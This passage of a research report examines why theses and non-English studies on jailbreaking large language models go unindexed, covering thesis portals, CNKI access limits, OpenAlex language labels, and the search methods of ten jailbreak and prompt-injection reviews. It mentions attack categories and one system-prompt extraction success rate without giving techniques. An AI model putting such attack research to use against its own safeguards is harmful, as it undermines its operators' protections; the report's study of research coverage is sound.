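Kousha and Thelwall's *Google Books, Scopus, Microsoft Academic and Mendeley for impact assessment* (2020) covers 150,740 UK doctoral dissertations from 2009 to 2018. Only 12% had a citation in Scopus, 11% in Microsoft Academic and 9% in Google Books. Citations in Scopus and Microsoft Academic were more common in engineering, at 24%. The abstract gives that single figure for both indexes and for engineering as a whole, so it is only a rough guide to computer security.

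Results from single universities vary even more. In one study that Kousha and Thelwall review, about 41% of 612 engineering theses and dissertations at a South African university had a citation in Google Scholar. In another, the rate for technological sciences at the University of Salamanca in Spain was 4% (one thesis out of 25).

A search engine can index a thesis that has no citations, but the thesis may be hard to find. According to Westin's presentation, missing citations can lower an item's position in Google Scholar's results, and Martín-Martín and colleagues note that each search shows at most 1,000 results. A new thesis with no citations could therefore be indexed but not appear among the results of a broad search. Searching for its exact title would probably find it, but only someone who already knew about the thesis could do that.

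### Why master's theses are harder to find

Many specialised services concentrate on doctorates. The British Library's EThOS covers only doctoral theses from UK universities. The French national portal, theses.fr, lists 470,660 doctoral theses and another 78,682 in preparation. The Information Today survey also searched mainly for doctorates and called it unfortunate that some websites mix them with master's and bachelor's work.

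Records for master's theses can be less detailed than those for doctoral theses in the same index. According to the University of Edinburgh's guide, ProQuest's records have included 350-word abstracts for doctoral theses since July 1980 and 150-word abstracts for master's theses since 1988. A shorter abstract gives a keyword search less text to match, and a student who tested several attacks might have room to name only one or two.

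Researchers also cite master's theses less often than doctoral dissertations. Kousha and Thelwall report that a 2018 study by Rasuli, Schöpfel and Prost searched the reference lists in Scopus and found that about 1.5% of publications cited a thesis. Doctoral dissertations accounted for 69% of these cases and master's theses for 21%, although universities award far more master's degrees than doctorates. Many master's degrees don't require a thesis, so this comparison exaggerates the difference. With fewer citations, a master's thesis is less likely to rank highly in Google Scholar or to appear in the reference lists in Scopus.

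The early theses on jailbreaks are probably mostly master's theses, which the indexes cover least well. A doctorate usually takes three years or more, so few students who chose the topic after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could have finished before 2026. Master's students could finish within a year or two, and several in the sample finished in 2024.

### What happens when a thesis service closes

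Before a cyberattack disabled it in October 2023, the national thesis service EThOS had records for more than 600,000 theses and about 80,000 thesis views a month, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Give PhD archive attention it deserves,’ British Library urged* (2026). Most of the theses still existed in university repositories, but without EThOS researchers could no longer search them all together. Caroline Ball, a former university librarian, told the magazine that people had to know which repositories existed and then search them one by one.

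The damage spread to services that relied on EThOS. EBSCO Open, a free index of theses, had apparently taken its UK records from EThOS, so its links to UK theses stopped working and it added no more of them after the attack. *What is Happening to EThOS records in Summon?* describes a partial repair to the search systems that Ex Libris supplies to university libraries. The company redirected the links to the universities' own websites, which restored access to about 60% of UK doctoral theses.

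Google Scholar may have lost records too. It had about 264,000 records from EThOS in 2018, and according to its guidelines, it can drop documents when its crawlers cannot reach their pages. Copies from the universities' own repositories would have limited any loss, but the size of that loss is unknown.

EThOS is back in a reduced form. The British Library's *E-Theses Online Service (EThOS) update* (2026), dated 8 July, describes a new platform with more than 650,000 records. EThOS no longer stores theses, but links to university repositories where it can. More than 400,000 theses are free to download through these links.

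The library has added about 14,000 theses since the cyberattack and acknowledges a backlog. Kousha and Thelwall's UK sample averaged about 15,000 theses a year. At that rate, UK universities would have produced about 41,000 between October 2023 and July 2026. EThOS therefore probably lacks most doctoral theses from those years, when research on jailbreaks grew fastest.

DART-Europe, a portal for European theses, closed permanently on 3 February 2025. In January 2021 it had 889,442 theses from 535 universities in 26 countries, according to *DART-Europe* (2019, since updated) by LIBER, the association of European research libraries. *DART-Europe E-theses Portal*, by Slovenia's national library (NUK), describes the collection as including master's theses. Ex Libris' *DART-Europe* attributes the closure mainly to ageing software that no one was still developing and a lack of resources to replace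 it.

A third service, the international Global ETD Search, had also been inaccessible for several months when Information Today checked it in August 2025, so anyone reviewing the literature that month could not use any of the three. The same search today could produce different results even if no one had written another thesis, because EThOS is available again and other indexes, especially OpenAlex, have added records.

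## What is lost when the research is not in English?

Chinese theses are probably the largest loss. China's main thesis database sells access by subject, and the free indexes that people abroad rely on now take almost nothing from it. Chinese journal papers on jailbreaks are easier to find because many have an English abstract. For Korean, Japanese, Russian, Turkish and Portuguese, the available figures cover research in general but not research on attacks on AI.

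### English in Scopus, Web of Science and OpenAlex

Scopus and Web of Science contain little research in languages other than English. *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources* (Visser, van Eck and Waltman, 2020) found that 90% of the documents in Scopus and 96% of those in Web of Science were in English. Only 21% of the non-English documents in Scopus had a match in Web of Science, and 57% of those in Web of Science had a match in Scopus, so anyone looking for Portuguese or Chinese papers needs to search both.

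OpenAlex has broader language coverage than Web of Science. *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2024) compared the language labels on articles from 2000 to 2020. English made up more than 96% of the articles in Web of Science but 75% of those in OpenAlex. Japanese was 31 times more common in OpenAlex than in Web of Science, and Korean was 60 times more common.

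Many of these language labels are wrong. Céspedes and colleagues sampled 6,836 articles from OpenAlex, and 14 people tried to check the language of each full text. Of the 5,747 articles they could check, 14.7% were not in the language on the label. Russian labels were right 96% of the time, but Chinese labels were right only 64% of the time. After correcting for these errors, the researchers estimated that 68% of OpenAlex is in English, and that about 5.5 million Chinese, 4 million Russian and 3.6 million Korean articles are wrongly labeled as English.

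OpenAlex mislabels the language of some papers because it runs language-detection software on the abstract, or on the title if there is no abstract, and never on the full text. A Chinese-language paper with an English abstract is therefore labeled as English. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of research on the index, adds that some journals publish articles and abstracts in several languages at once, which makes detection even less reliable.

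The estimates in millions are rough because Céspedes and colleagues scaled them up from at most 1,335 articles labelled as English. The Korean figure is also hard to reconcile with *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025), in which Zheng, Miao and colleagues checked papers labelled as English from South Korean institutions and found that few were in another language. They could sample only papers with an institution recorded in OpenAlex, which many works lack, so they may have missed the most poorly described Korean papers.

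Two indexes can record different languages for the same papers. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (Mongeon et al., 2025) compared almost 6 million records found in both Web of Science and OpenAlex. Chinese was the fifth most common language according to Web of Science, but OpenAlex labelled only 394 of the records as Chinese, too few to reach its top ten.

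A reviewer who limits an OpenAlex search to Chinese will miss many Chinese papers about jailbreaks, because their English abstracts cause OpenAlex's software to mislabel their language. An English keyword search can find these papers, since the abstracts contain the keywords, but if the review accepts only English, the reviewer may then discard them on opening the file.

### CNKI and foreign access

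The China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a commercial database, holds an estimated 90% or more of the scholarly publications that appear in China, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). It has over 500,000 doctoral dissertations from 532 institutions, according to *CDMD-CDFD*, a fact sheet from East View, CNKI's distributor in North America and the UK. It is more selective about master's theses. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University's catalogue entry, *學位論文庫 (via CNKI 中國知網)*, refers to outstanding master's theses from leading universities, so an ordinary one on jailbreaks from a smaller university might not be there.

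China's internet regulator imposed new requirements on CNKI in March 2023, just as jailbreak research was getting started. From 1 April, CNKI suspended foreign users' full-text downloads of theses, conference proceedings, patents and statistics. Librarians abroad responded by issuing *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023).

CNKI sells its theses in ten subject series, and access to them was restored in stages. Computing most naturally belongs in Series I, which East View's *China Doctoral Dissertations (CDMD-CDFD)* (2024) lists as electronics and information science. East View's *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored* (2024) reports that only three series had reopened in March 2024, all in the humanities, social sciences and economics. Subscribers to the thesis databases could not see even abstracts from Series I, although a separate product for overseas readers still showed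 abstracts. The California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024) reports that all ten series were back by April 2024.

Restored access does little for a library that never bought the relevant series. The University of California has Series F, G, H and J, which cover subjects such as literature, law, education and economics. A UCSB Library page describes the Santa Barbara campus's CNKI thesis access as "all non-STEM modules", so researchers there can download a Chinese thesis on the economics of AI but not one on attacking AI. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University, by contrast, subscribes to information technology theses from 2011 onwards. In Taiwan, an institute of Academia Sinica has had the full-text thesis databases since July 2025, but only through CNKI's international site, not its Taiwanese one, according to *即日起續訂CNKI中國知網資料庫並擴大使用內容* (2025), an Academia Sinica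 notice to library users.

English speakers with a subscription can still search Chinese research through CNKI. East View's *Academic Reference* describes a CNKI product with an English interface and over 17 million English abstracts, including some from doctoral and master's theses. CNKI's journal database also supports searches across Chinese and English, according to its distributor, East View.

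Other search services can't make up for a missing subscription. Zheng and colleagues found that OpenAlex took about 60% to 70% of its Chinese publications from CNKI between 2003 and 2011, and almost none by 2016. They counted only publications labelled as English, but nearly all the CNKI papers they sampled from that period were in Chinese. They suspect that CNKI's restrictions on overseas users blocked automatic collection. Their study covered journal articles, but theses are unlikely to have fared better. Library search systems have a similar gap. According to Ex Libris' *CNKI*, CNKI does not supply the company with records, so libraries that use Ex Libris systems can activate only outdated CNKI collections.

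### National portals in other countries

Several other countries have a national portal that is easier to search from abroad.

| Country | Portal | Theses it covers | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | CNKI | Doctoral and selected master's | Full text requires a subscription to the right subject |
| South Korea | RISS | Doctoral and master's | Free search; access to files varies by university |
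| Japan | CiNii Research | Mainly doctoral | Free search, with links to university repositories |
| Russia | Russian State Library | Doctoral and the lower "candidate" degree | Free catalogue; many full texts are restricted |
| Turkey | National Thesis Center | Doctoral and master's | Free search; authors can restrict the file |
| Brazil | BDTD | Doctoral and master's | Free search, with links to university repositories |

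The Japanese and Russian portals are the least useful for jailbreak research, because most early theses on the subject are probably master's theses. Japanese universities have had to put new doctoral dissertations online since 2013, but not master's theses. Turkey's portal is more promising because it collects master's theses from the whole country, and its records normally have abstracts in Turkish and English.

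Good national infrastructure also seems to improve the international indexes. Céspedes and colleagues found that OpenAlex's Portuguese and Spanish labels were right more than 90% of the time, and they attribute this partly to Latin America's network of open repositories and digital libraries. OpenAlex can collect good records from that network automatically, so a Brazilian thesis on prompt injection is much more likely to appear in OpenAlex than a Chinese one.

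Céspedes and colleagues rated OpenAlex's recall for Portuguese as moderate, so a search limited to Portuguese will miss some of the Portuguese papers in OpenAlex. They gave Japanese and Indonesian the same rating. Recall was worse for Russian. Articles labelled as Russian nearly always were Russian, but OpenAlex held almost three times as many Russian articles as the labels suggested.

### Which search terms find Chinese jailbreak papers?

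Six Chinese publications show how much search results depend on the search term. *Jailbreak Attack for Large Language Models* (2024) is a survey that sorts jailbreaks into those written by hand, generated by a model or found by an optimisation method. *Survey of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025), on the same journal website, covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoors (hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model). *Jailbreak Attack and Defense of Large Language Models* (2025) is a magazine article from the China Computer Federation.

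The other three are also surveys. *A review of black-box jailbreak attacks on large language models for optimization* (Tao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks that need no access to a model's inner workings. Tao works at a Chinese army engineering university, and the survey appeared in Sichuan University's journal. *大语言模型越狱攻击* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines the origins of jailbreaks and the contest between attack and defence. *面向大语言模型的越狱攻击与防御综述* (Liang, He and colleagues) reviews attacks and defences together.

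All six records have an English abstract. The first four also have an English title, but the university web pages for the surveys by Li and Liang show only a Chinese title. None of the six has a known English full text or arXiv version, though one may exist under another title.

The usual Chinese term for a jailbreak is 越狱攻击, literally "prison-escape attack". The table shows the results of searching only the titles in these six records.

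| Search term | Titles found | Titles missed |
|---|---|---|
| jailbreak | 3 | The surveys by Li and Liang, and the one on adversarial attacks |
| 越狱攻击 (jailbreak attack) | 5 | The survey on adversarial attacks |
| 对抗性攻击 (adversarial attack) | 1 | The other five |
| prompt injection, or 提示注入 | 0 | All six |

Searching the titles in English finds only half of these six papers, and neither word for "jailbreak" finds the survey on adversarial attacks. Searching the abstracts for the English word "jailbreak" finds at least five of the six, and very probably the sixth, whose Chinese abstract names jailbreaks as one of four main types of attack and also mentions prompt injection.

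An abstract helps only if the index includes it. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintain a large research database called the Merged Academic Corpus. According to ETO's *Documentation*, 51% of its articles have no abstract in any language. An English search will not find the survey by Li and colleagues if the index holds only its Chinese title.

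Japanese writers can translate "jailbreak" as 脱獄 or spell it phonetically as ジェイルブレイク. Russian writers often transliterate it as джейлбрейк. Portuguese writers tend to keep the English spelling, but a Brazilian may write "injeção de prompt" for prompt injection. An English query will find a Portuguese thesis with "jailbreak" in the title but miss one about "injeção de prompt". Translating the query can also fail, because a search for 脱獄 will not match ジェイルブレイク unless the search engine treats them as synonyms.

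A search in Chinese needs more than one term. Taiwanese authors write 越獄, in traditional characters, while authors in mainland China write 越狱, in simplified ones, and some search systems do not convert between the two. The word also brings up papers about unlocking phones, as "jailbreak" does in English.

Broad search terms can mislead too. 人工智能安全 means both "AI safety" and "AI security", as the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI explains in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). A search for it will return papers on data protection and network defence along with work on jailbreaks. An English search for "AI safety" can miss relevant papers, because a Chinese author may have translated the same phrase as "AI security".

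All six examples are surveys or overviews, not theses, and all have English abstracts, so they are likely among the easier Chinese works to find. A thesis in Series I of CNKI that tests known attacks on a Chinese model would probably be harder to find.

### Chinese work missing from AI safety counts

CSET used to include CNKI in its collection of scholarly literature, alongside Web of Science, arXiv and other sources. CSET's brief *Counting AI Research* compared trends in AI publications with and without CNKI and warned that the choice of sources could change the results. CSET and ETO have since lost access to CNKI. The Merged Academic Corpus now has over 280 million articles from five sources, but ETO cautions that many Chinese publications appear only in journals that none of the five covers.

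ETO's Research Almanac, a public tool for tracking research trends, is narrower still. It includes only articles with an English title or abstract because, according to ETO's *Documentation*, Chinese policies had made Chinese-language data hard to obtain. The same limit applies to Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), a chart based on CSET's figures, so China's share of AI research in the chart leaves out papers with only Chinese titles and abstracts.

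ETO's software labels an article as AI safety only if it has already labelled it as AI, which it does only for articles with an English title or abstract. A Chinese paper with neither therefore cannot be labelled as AI safety research, even if it is in the corpus. The six publications above could be labelled if their journals are among ETO's sources, but the software might still miss them. In a test, its AI safety classifier missed about a fifth of the relevant articles.

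Nobody appears to have published a current estimate of how many Chinese-language papers these counts leave out. In the six months before May 2024, Concordia AI counted an average of nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of advanced AI with substantial Chinese authorship, up from 6 a month in the preceding seven months. Some covered jailbreaking systems of several AI agents. But Concordia AI selected the papers by their authors' links to China, not by language, so the figures do not show how many were in Chinese. It released a newer edition of the report in July 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

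Specialists can miss Chinese work too. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing about AI for his newsletter ChinAI, had concluded that a safety benchmark from CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, was shrinking in scope. He later acknowledged in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that he had overlooked detailed tests of models that write code. In July 2025 CAICT had rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and placed two in its high-risk category. Ding hadn't come across the report, and since he reads Chinese, language can't have been the obstacle.

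### Do attack researchers publish in English anyway?

The loss may well be small, because researchers with a new attack usually want other researchers and the big AI companies to read about it, so they write in English. The publication figures for China are consistent with this. Zheng and colleagues found that from 2016 onwards, once OpenAlex was no longer taking in records from CNKI, its count of English-language papers from China almost matched those of Scopus and Web of Science. The six Chinese publications are also consistent with a small loss, because they mainly review existing attacks for Chinese readers.

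arXiv's own numbers point the same way, though less strongly than they seem to. Only about 1% of its submissions are in another language, according to Slashdot's summary of a report in *Nature*. But people who want to publish in Chinese or Russian have little reason to choose arXiv, so the figure reveals little about how much they write elsewhere.

arXiv's new language rule pushes authors further towards English. Before February 2026, a paper in French or Portuguese needed only an English abstract. Authors may use AI for the full translation they now need, and according to Feder, the free translation software now available settled the decision. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, still advises authors to check the result, because in arXiv's experience AI translation is "good but not good enough". SSRN, a preprint server best known for social science and law, went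 further and stopped accepting non-English papers on 1 December 2025, even those with an English abstract, according to *Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?* (2026).

A student can now translate a short paper easily, but checking a translation of a 100-page thesis takes much longer. Many will translate only the part with a new result, if they translate anything. New attacks will then usually reach English readers, while tests of known attacks, especially on local models, are more likely to stay in Chinese, Korean or Portuguese. Some of those tests could matter abroad because developers around the world build on open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download and run. A weakness that a student finds in Chinese may also affect a product in English.

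## Do literature reviews on jailbreaks and AI safety search for theses?

Many people who work on AI security read literature reviews instead of searching databases. They are unlikely to find a thesis that no review includes, even if it is in English and well indexed in Google Scholar.

Recent reviews of attacks on language models do not appear to search for theses. This section compares ten studies from 2025 and 2026, and none is known to have used a university archive, a national thesis portal or a thesis database. Four used Google Scholar or OpenAlex, which include theses among other works, so their searches could have found a thesis by chance. The ten are not a random sample, but they include several of the newest and largest reviews.

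### Where the reviewers searched

Some reviewers relied on subscription indexes. Singh and Gupta (2026), in *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, counted publications in Scopus and Web of Science. They accepted only journal articles and conference papers in English, and removed 65 duplicates from 475 records, leaving 410. They acknowledge missing studies available only on arXiv, in the ACM Digital Library or as industry white papers, but that list does not include theses or studies in other languages.

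A systematic review is a literature review with search sources and inclusion rules set in advance. *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Correia, Achjian et al., 2026) used Scopus as its main source. The Scopus search returned 217 works, and academic references from the NIST terminology report brought the total to 250. The team kept 71 of these and added 17 that covered important strategies missing from the first set. The review does not list Brazil's free national thesis portal among its sources, although most of the team works at the University of São Paulo.

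Other reviewers searched where computer scientists usually publish. In *SoK*, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks that unfold over several turns of conversation. (This is not the Li team that wrote the Chinese survey discussed above.) They searched six sources: arXiv, the ACL Anthology of language-technology papers, the USENIX Security conference, the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore and OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions. By 10 August 2026 they had 60 records. They kept 56, of which 45 were attack methods and 11 were surveys, benchmarks and similar works.

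*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) used four sources of the same kind and kept 78 of 183 results. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* relied on Promptfoo's database, which has no published rules for including papers.

Three teams used Google Scholar. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in an SoK on jailbreaks of AI agents, combined it with five other sources and found 271 candidate studies or methods on attacks and 88 on defences. *LLM in the Middle* combined it with three other sources. Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) used it as their main search engine in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*. They needed a collection of published attacks to try on customised versions of ChatGPT and weren't writing a review as such.

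The last two studies cover broader subjects. *Security Risks of Large Language Models* (Diaz Parra, 2026) reviewed threats to organisations and kept 45 journal articles from 396 records. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) compared AI safety research from five companies and six American universities. Most of its papers came from OpenAlex, and others came from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI.

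| Study | Places searched | Languages | Document types accepted | Found and kept | Theses among the works kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Gupta | Scopus, Web of Science | English only | Journal articles and conference papers | 475 found, 410 kept | None allowed |
| Correia and colleagues | Scopus, references in the NIST report | English only | No rule on type, but must be free to read | 250 found, 71 kept, 17 added | Not known |
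| Li and colleagues | arXiv, OpenReview, ACL Anthology, USENIX Security, ACM, IEEE | Not stated | Papers, preprints and project releases | 60 found, 56 kept | None in the 127 references |
| *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* | arXiv, IEEE, ACM, USENIX | Not stated | Peer-reviewed, or from established security venues or preprint servers | 183 found, 78 kept | Not known |
| *Talk is (Not) Cheap* | Promptfoo's database | Not stated | arXiv papers | 932 used | Only if posted on arXiv |
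| Mia and colleagues | Google Scholar, ACM, IEEE, ACL Anthology, arXiv, OpenReview | Not stated | No rule stated | 271 attack and 88 defence candidates; 116 attacks and 63 defences kept | Not known |
| *LLM in the Middle* | Google Scholar, ACM, IEEE, arXiv | Not stated | No rule stated | 2,217 found, 156 kept, 42 added | Not known |
| Wu and colleagues | Mainly Google Scholar | Not stated | Peer-reviewed papers | 13 attack papers kept | None |
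| Diaz Parra | Not known | Not known | Peer-reviewed journal articles | 396 found, 45 kept | None allowed |
| Strauss and colleagues | OpenAlex, two company websites | Not stated | Research papers and company research posts | 9,439 on generative AI, 1,178 of them on safety | Not known |

Only two of the ten studies state a language rule, but all the published search terms are in English, so the searches would almost certainly miss a thesis without an English abstract.

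The best-known review of AI safety, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), doesn't fit in the table. It drew on more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union. The experts had full discretion over the content, according to the summary, which doesn't describe a literature search. A thesis can get into a report written this way if one of the experts happens to know about it.

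### Not searched, or searched and excluded?

A thesis can be missing from a review because the reviewers didn't search where it was kept, or because they found it and rejected it. To include it, they would have to search another source in the first case and change their inclusion criteria in the second.

The studies seem to miss theses more often because they don't search for them than because they exclude them. Five of the ten used sources built around papers, so they couldn't have found most theses even without an exclusion rule. Singh and Gupta had a rule against other document types, but it probably removed few theses or none, because Scopus and the main part of Web of Science don't include them.

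The number of works a review excludes can be misleading for the same reason. Correia and colleagues rejected only one of their 250 works for not being in English, but about 90% of Scopus is in English, so most of the selection had already happened when they chose the database. The single rejection therefore doesn't show that almost nothing on the subject exists in other languages.

Wu and colleagues' review is the clearest example of searching a source that includes theses and then excluding them. They searched Google Scholar but accepted only peer-reviewed papers. They don't report how many results they rejected, so we can't tell how many theses they excluded, if any.

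*LLM in the Middle* gives much more detail. It follows PRISMA, a standard for reporting how reviewers narrowed down their search results. The team started with 2,217 records and removed 214 duplicates. They rejected 1,487 works by title and 80 by abstract, which left 436 to read in full. They dropped 106 of these for lacking substantial discussion and 93 for being only loosely relevant, then set aside 81 that were reviews or similar background works. That left 156 studies, and they added another 42 from the reference lists.

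These figures group the exclusions by reason but not by document type, so they don't show whether any of the 2,217 records was a thesis. The team judged quality subjectively and stated no rule against theses, so a long and careful master's thesis could have passed if its title made the subject clear.

But a thesis would first have had to appear in the search results. The query combined six terms for language models with 16 for security, including common words such as "risk" and "protection". It must match far more works than the 1,000 that Google Scholar displays, so a new thesis with no citations would probably have been beyond the last page. A search of Google Scholar can therefore miss theses that it indexes.

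Several teams also followed citations. Searching backwards through reference lists will seldom lead to a thesis, because researchers rarely cite theses. Searching forwards, through later works that cite a known paper, is more promising, because almost any thesis on jailbreaks will cite the famous attacks. Li and colleagues and Mia and colleagues searched in both directions. Neither team names the index it used for the forward search, although the index largely determines whether theses appear. Google Scholar lists theses among citing works, while Scopus does not.

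Strauss and colleagues limited their study to 11 institutions, which also excluded most theses. Of the 13 theses in the sample above, only the two from MIT could have qualified, and only if they had OpenAlex records that named MIT. OpenAlex added its large collection of repository records only after the study period ended.

### What the guidelines for multivocal reviews ask for

Reviewers in computer science often follow guidelines from software engineering. According to *Benefitting from the Grey Literature in Software Engineering Research*, the standard guidelines for systematic reviews do not explicitly discuss grey literature, which includes theses. Correia and colleagues based their method on software engineering guidelines by Barbara Kitchenham.

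Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä (2017) wrote *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews* to fill this gap. A multivocal review is a systematic review that includes both grey literature and peer-reviewed papers. The name comes from education research, where reviewers wanted to hear from teachers and school officials as well as academics.

The guidelines start with whether a review needs grey literature. Reviewers answer seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the published evidence is thin and whether context matters to the results. A single "yes" suggests including grey literature. Garousi and colleagues admit that context almost always matters in software engineering, so the checklist will rarely rule grey literature out. They do advise against including it for mature topics that only academics work on.

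Reviewers should then decide early which kinds of grey literature they want, and justify the choice. For the search, the guidelines suggest general web search engines, specialised databases and websites, direct contact with people in the field, and links and reference lists. The examples include arXiv but not university repositories.

Because a web search can return over a million results, reviewers also need a rule for when to stop. They can stop when new sources no longer add new ideas, read a fixed number of results, or collect everything available. In their review of software testing, Garousi and colleagues looked at the first 100 Google results and continued only if the last page still contained something useful. A search for theses could be much more complete, since a repository search for "jailbreak" is likely to return only dozens of records.

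Finally, reviewers score each source for quality. The checklist has 20 items, which cover criteria such as the author's expertise, the method, the balance of the argument, the novelty and the number of citations or links. Theses, books and government reports get full marks for type of outlet, videos get half a mark and blog posts get none.

The worked example is less favourable to theses than this sounds. Garousi and colleagues scored five randomly chosen sources from their own review, one of them a 2007 bachelor's thesis from Linköping University in Sweden. The thesis came last with 12 points out of 20, behind a blog post with 13 and a YouTube video with 15.5. It lost a point because its authors had published nothing else in the field, which will be true of most students. It lost two more for novelty, though mainly because its subject only partly overlapped with the review's. It would still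 have been included under the pass mark of 10 that Garousi and colleagues suggest as an example.

The guidelines support including company blogs more strongly than student research. Four of the seven opening questions concern practitioners or the gap between research and practice, whereas a typical thesis is as academic as a conference paper. Reviewers can follow the guidelines carefully and collect plenty of grey literature without searching a university archive.

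### A multivocal review without theses

Li and colleagues did more or less that. They cite the guidelines and say they followed them in combining peer-reviewed papers with other relevant sources. The other sources were preprints and project releases, which they considered particularly important because jailbreak research moves so quickly. They explain this choice, which the guidelines allow, but they don't mention theses or say why they left them out.

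The review's 127 references include no theses. University research does appear in the form of papers, including the conference version of Xu's comparison study and the March 2025 preprint on a jailbreak method from KTH in Stockholm.

Li and colleagues probably did not think of looking for theses. Concern about quality is an unlikely reason for the omission, because one of the 45 attack methods comes from an anonymous manuscript that was submitted for peer review in 2026 and had no publication decision. A master's thesis has a named author, a supervisor and examiners who have passed it.

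The review also omits the RedTWIZ preprint, which is harder to explain. RedTWIZ describes a system for multi-turn jailbreaks, the subject of the review, and had been on arXiv for ten months when Li and colleagues finished searching. Their search terms included "multi-turn", "jailbreak" and "red teaming". They rejected only four of their 60 records and do not name those four, so RedTWIZ was either one of them or, more probably, not among the 60.

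So a review can miss an arXiv paper even when the reviewers search arXiv for its topic. If a careful team can overlook a ten-author preprint from a well-publicised competition, the absence of Soares's thesis on the same project is not strong evidence of a bias against theses. A fair test would compare how often reviews miss theses with how often they miss preprints on the same subject.

### Peer-review rules

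Even when reviewers find a thesis, three common practices make them less likely to include it. The most obvious is requiring peer review. Wu and colleagues excluded works that weren't peer reviewed "unless a scholarly counterpart existed", citing established practice in software engineering. Correia and colleagues chose Scopus because it indexes peer-reviewed work from reputable publishers. Singh and Gupta chose their two indexes partly for their strict standards, and they note that journal articles and conference papers are the main formats in computer science.

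These are reasonable grounds. A reviewer with hundreds of works to read cannot repeat the experiments, and peer review at least means that other specialists have looked for mistakes. Thesis examiners decide whether a student deserves a degree, and they can pass a thesis with weak experiments if the student has understood and discussed the weaknesses.

The argument is much less convincing in reviews that accept preprints, as most of the ten do. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* accepts works that are peer-reviewed or come from "established security venues/preprint servers". Because this rule depends on where a work is kept, a student's paper qualifies once it is on arXiv, even if no one has reviewed it, but a thesis that two or three academics have examined does not qualify if it is only in a university archive.

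Wu and colleagues make an exception to their rule for works with a scholarly counterpart, which allows some theses in. A rule like theirs would include Xu's comparison of attacks and defences, because a conference published it, but not Clip, which has no known peer-reviewed version. The exception helps least with the replications and failed experiments that students are least likely to turn into papers.

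Diaz Parra went further and kept only journal articles. That excludes theses and also conference papers, where most of the original research on jailbreaks appears.

### Citation counts and prominence

Citation thresholds are less common. Among the ten studies, only Wu and colleagues describe using citations to choose between works. They ranked candidates partly by Google Scholar citations but set no minimum, and they allowed recent papers with few citations if they seemed novel. When two papers described similar attacks, however, they kept the one with more citations "to avoid redundancy".

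This made sense for their purposes, because they wanted one good example of each kind of attack to test and it did not matter who had described it first. In a history of attack research, the same rule would be a serious problem for theses. If a student describes an attack in a thesis in June and a well-known laboratory publishes something similar in October, the laboratory's paper will soon have more citations, so the reviewer will keep it and leave out the earlier thesis.

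Wu and colleagues' own results are a good argument against a stricter threshold. Their 13 papers include a short "student abstract" from a 2025 conference, for which they list no citation count. Its attack was the second most successful of 12 at extracting hidden instructions from the better-protected chatbots, working on 63.2% of them. The attack from the most-cited paper, which has 721 citations, worked on none. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained ChatGPT to resist the well-known attacks. If so, a high citation count may even be a sign that an attack no longer works.

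Choosing works by institution has a similar effect to a citation threshold. In the 2025 preprint of their study, Strauss and colleagues say they chose the 11 companies and universities for their significant contributions to the field. This suits a comparison of leading institutions, but it excludes all papers and theses from Delft, Lisbon and Aalborg.

They included some grey literature. OpenAlex omits papers that companies publish only on their own websites, and it had nothing from Anthropic, so they collected research papers and research blog posts directly from Anthropic and OpenAI. They did not collect work directly from the archives of the six universities, so an MIT thesis could not enter the study the way an Anthropic blog post could.

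### Merging versions

Reviewers merge versions of the same work to avoid counting it twice. Li and colleagues wanted to count distinct methods, so they matched records by title, permanent identifier, publication version and the names of the attack methods. Mia and colleagues removed duplicates and preferred published versions to preprints.

When reviewers merge a thesis with a paper, they will nearly always keep the paper and drop the thesis. Often this does little harm, because the paper contains the main result and is easier to read. But a thesis can contain more than its paper. A reviewer who treated Xu's thesis as a duplicate of the comparison study would miss Clip, and one who merged Soares's thesis into the RedTWIZ paper could miss its account of a failed attempt to select better attacks.

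A review can also lose the date a technique first became public. Reviewers who keep only the published version will usually record its date, so a technique from a June thesis is dated to October if the paper came out then. Preprints have the same problem, but their original dates are easier to recover.

Automatic merging can also miss duplicates. Singh and Gupta used software that compares titles, authors and DOIs. All three can differ between a thesis and its paper, so such software could easily count them as separate works. Matching by the name of the attack, as Li and colleagues did, is more reliable if the student kept the name.

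Garousi and colleagues describe a better way to handle duplicates, from an earlier review in another field. When a peer-reviewed paper and a grey document reported the same study, the earlier reviewers treated the paper as the main source and kept the other document as a supplement. For attack research, this would avoid counting a study twice while preserving the thesis's extra experiments and earlier date.

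## Do threat monitors and vulnerability databases pick up theses?

Security teams often learn about new attacks from lists and databases that others maintain. No entry in the main ones is known to cite a thesis, although nobody appears to have checked all their references. The lists of research papers draw on arXiv, and most of the others collect incidents or software flaws, which theses seldom document.

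### Lists of papers

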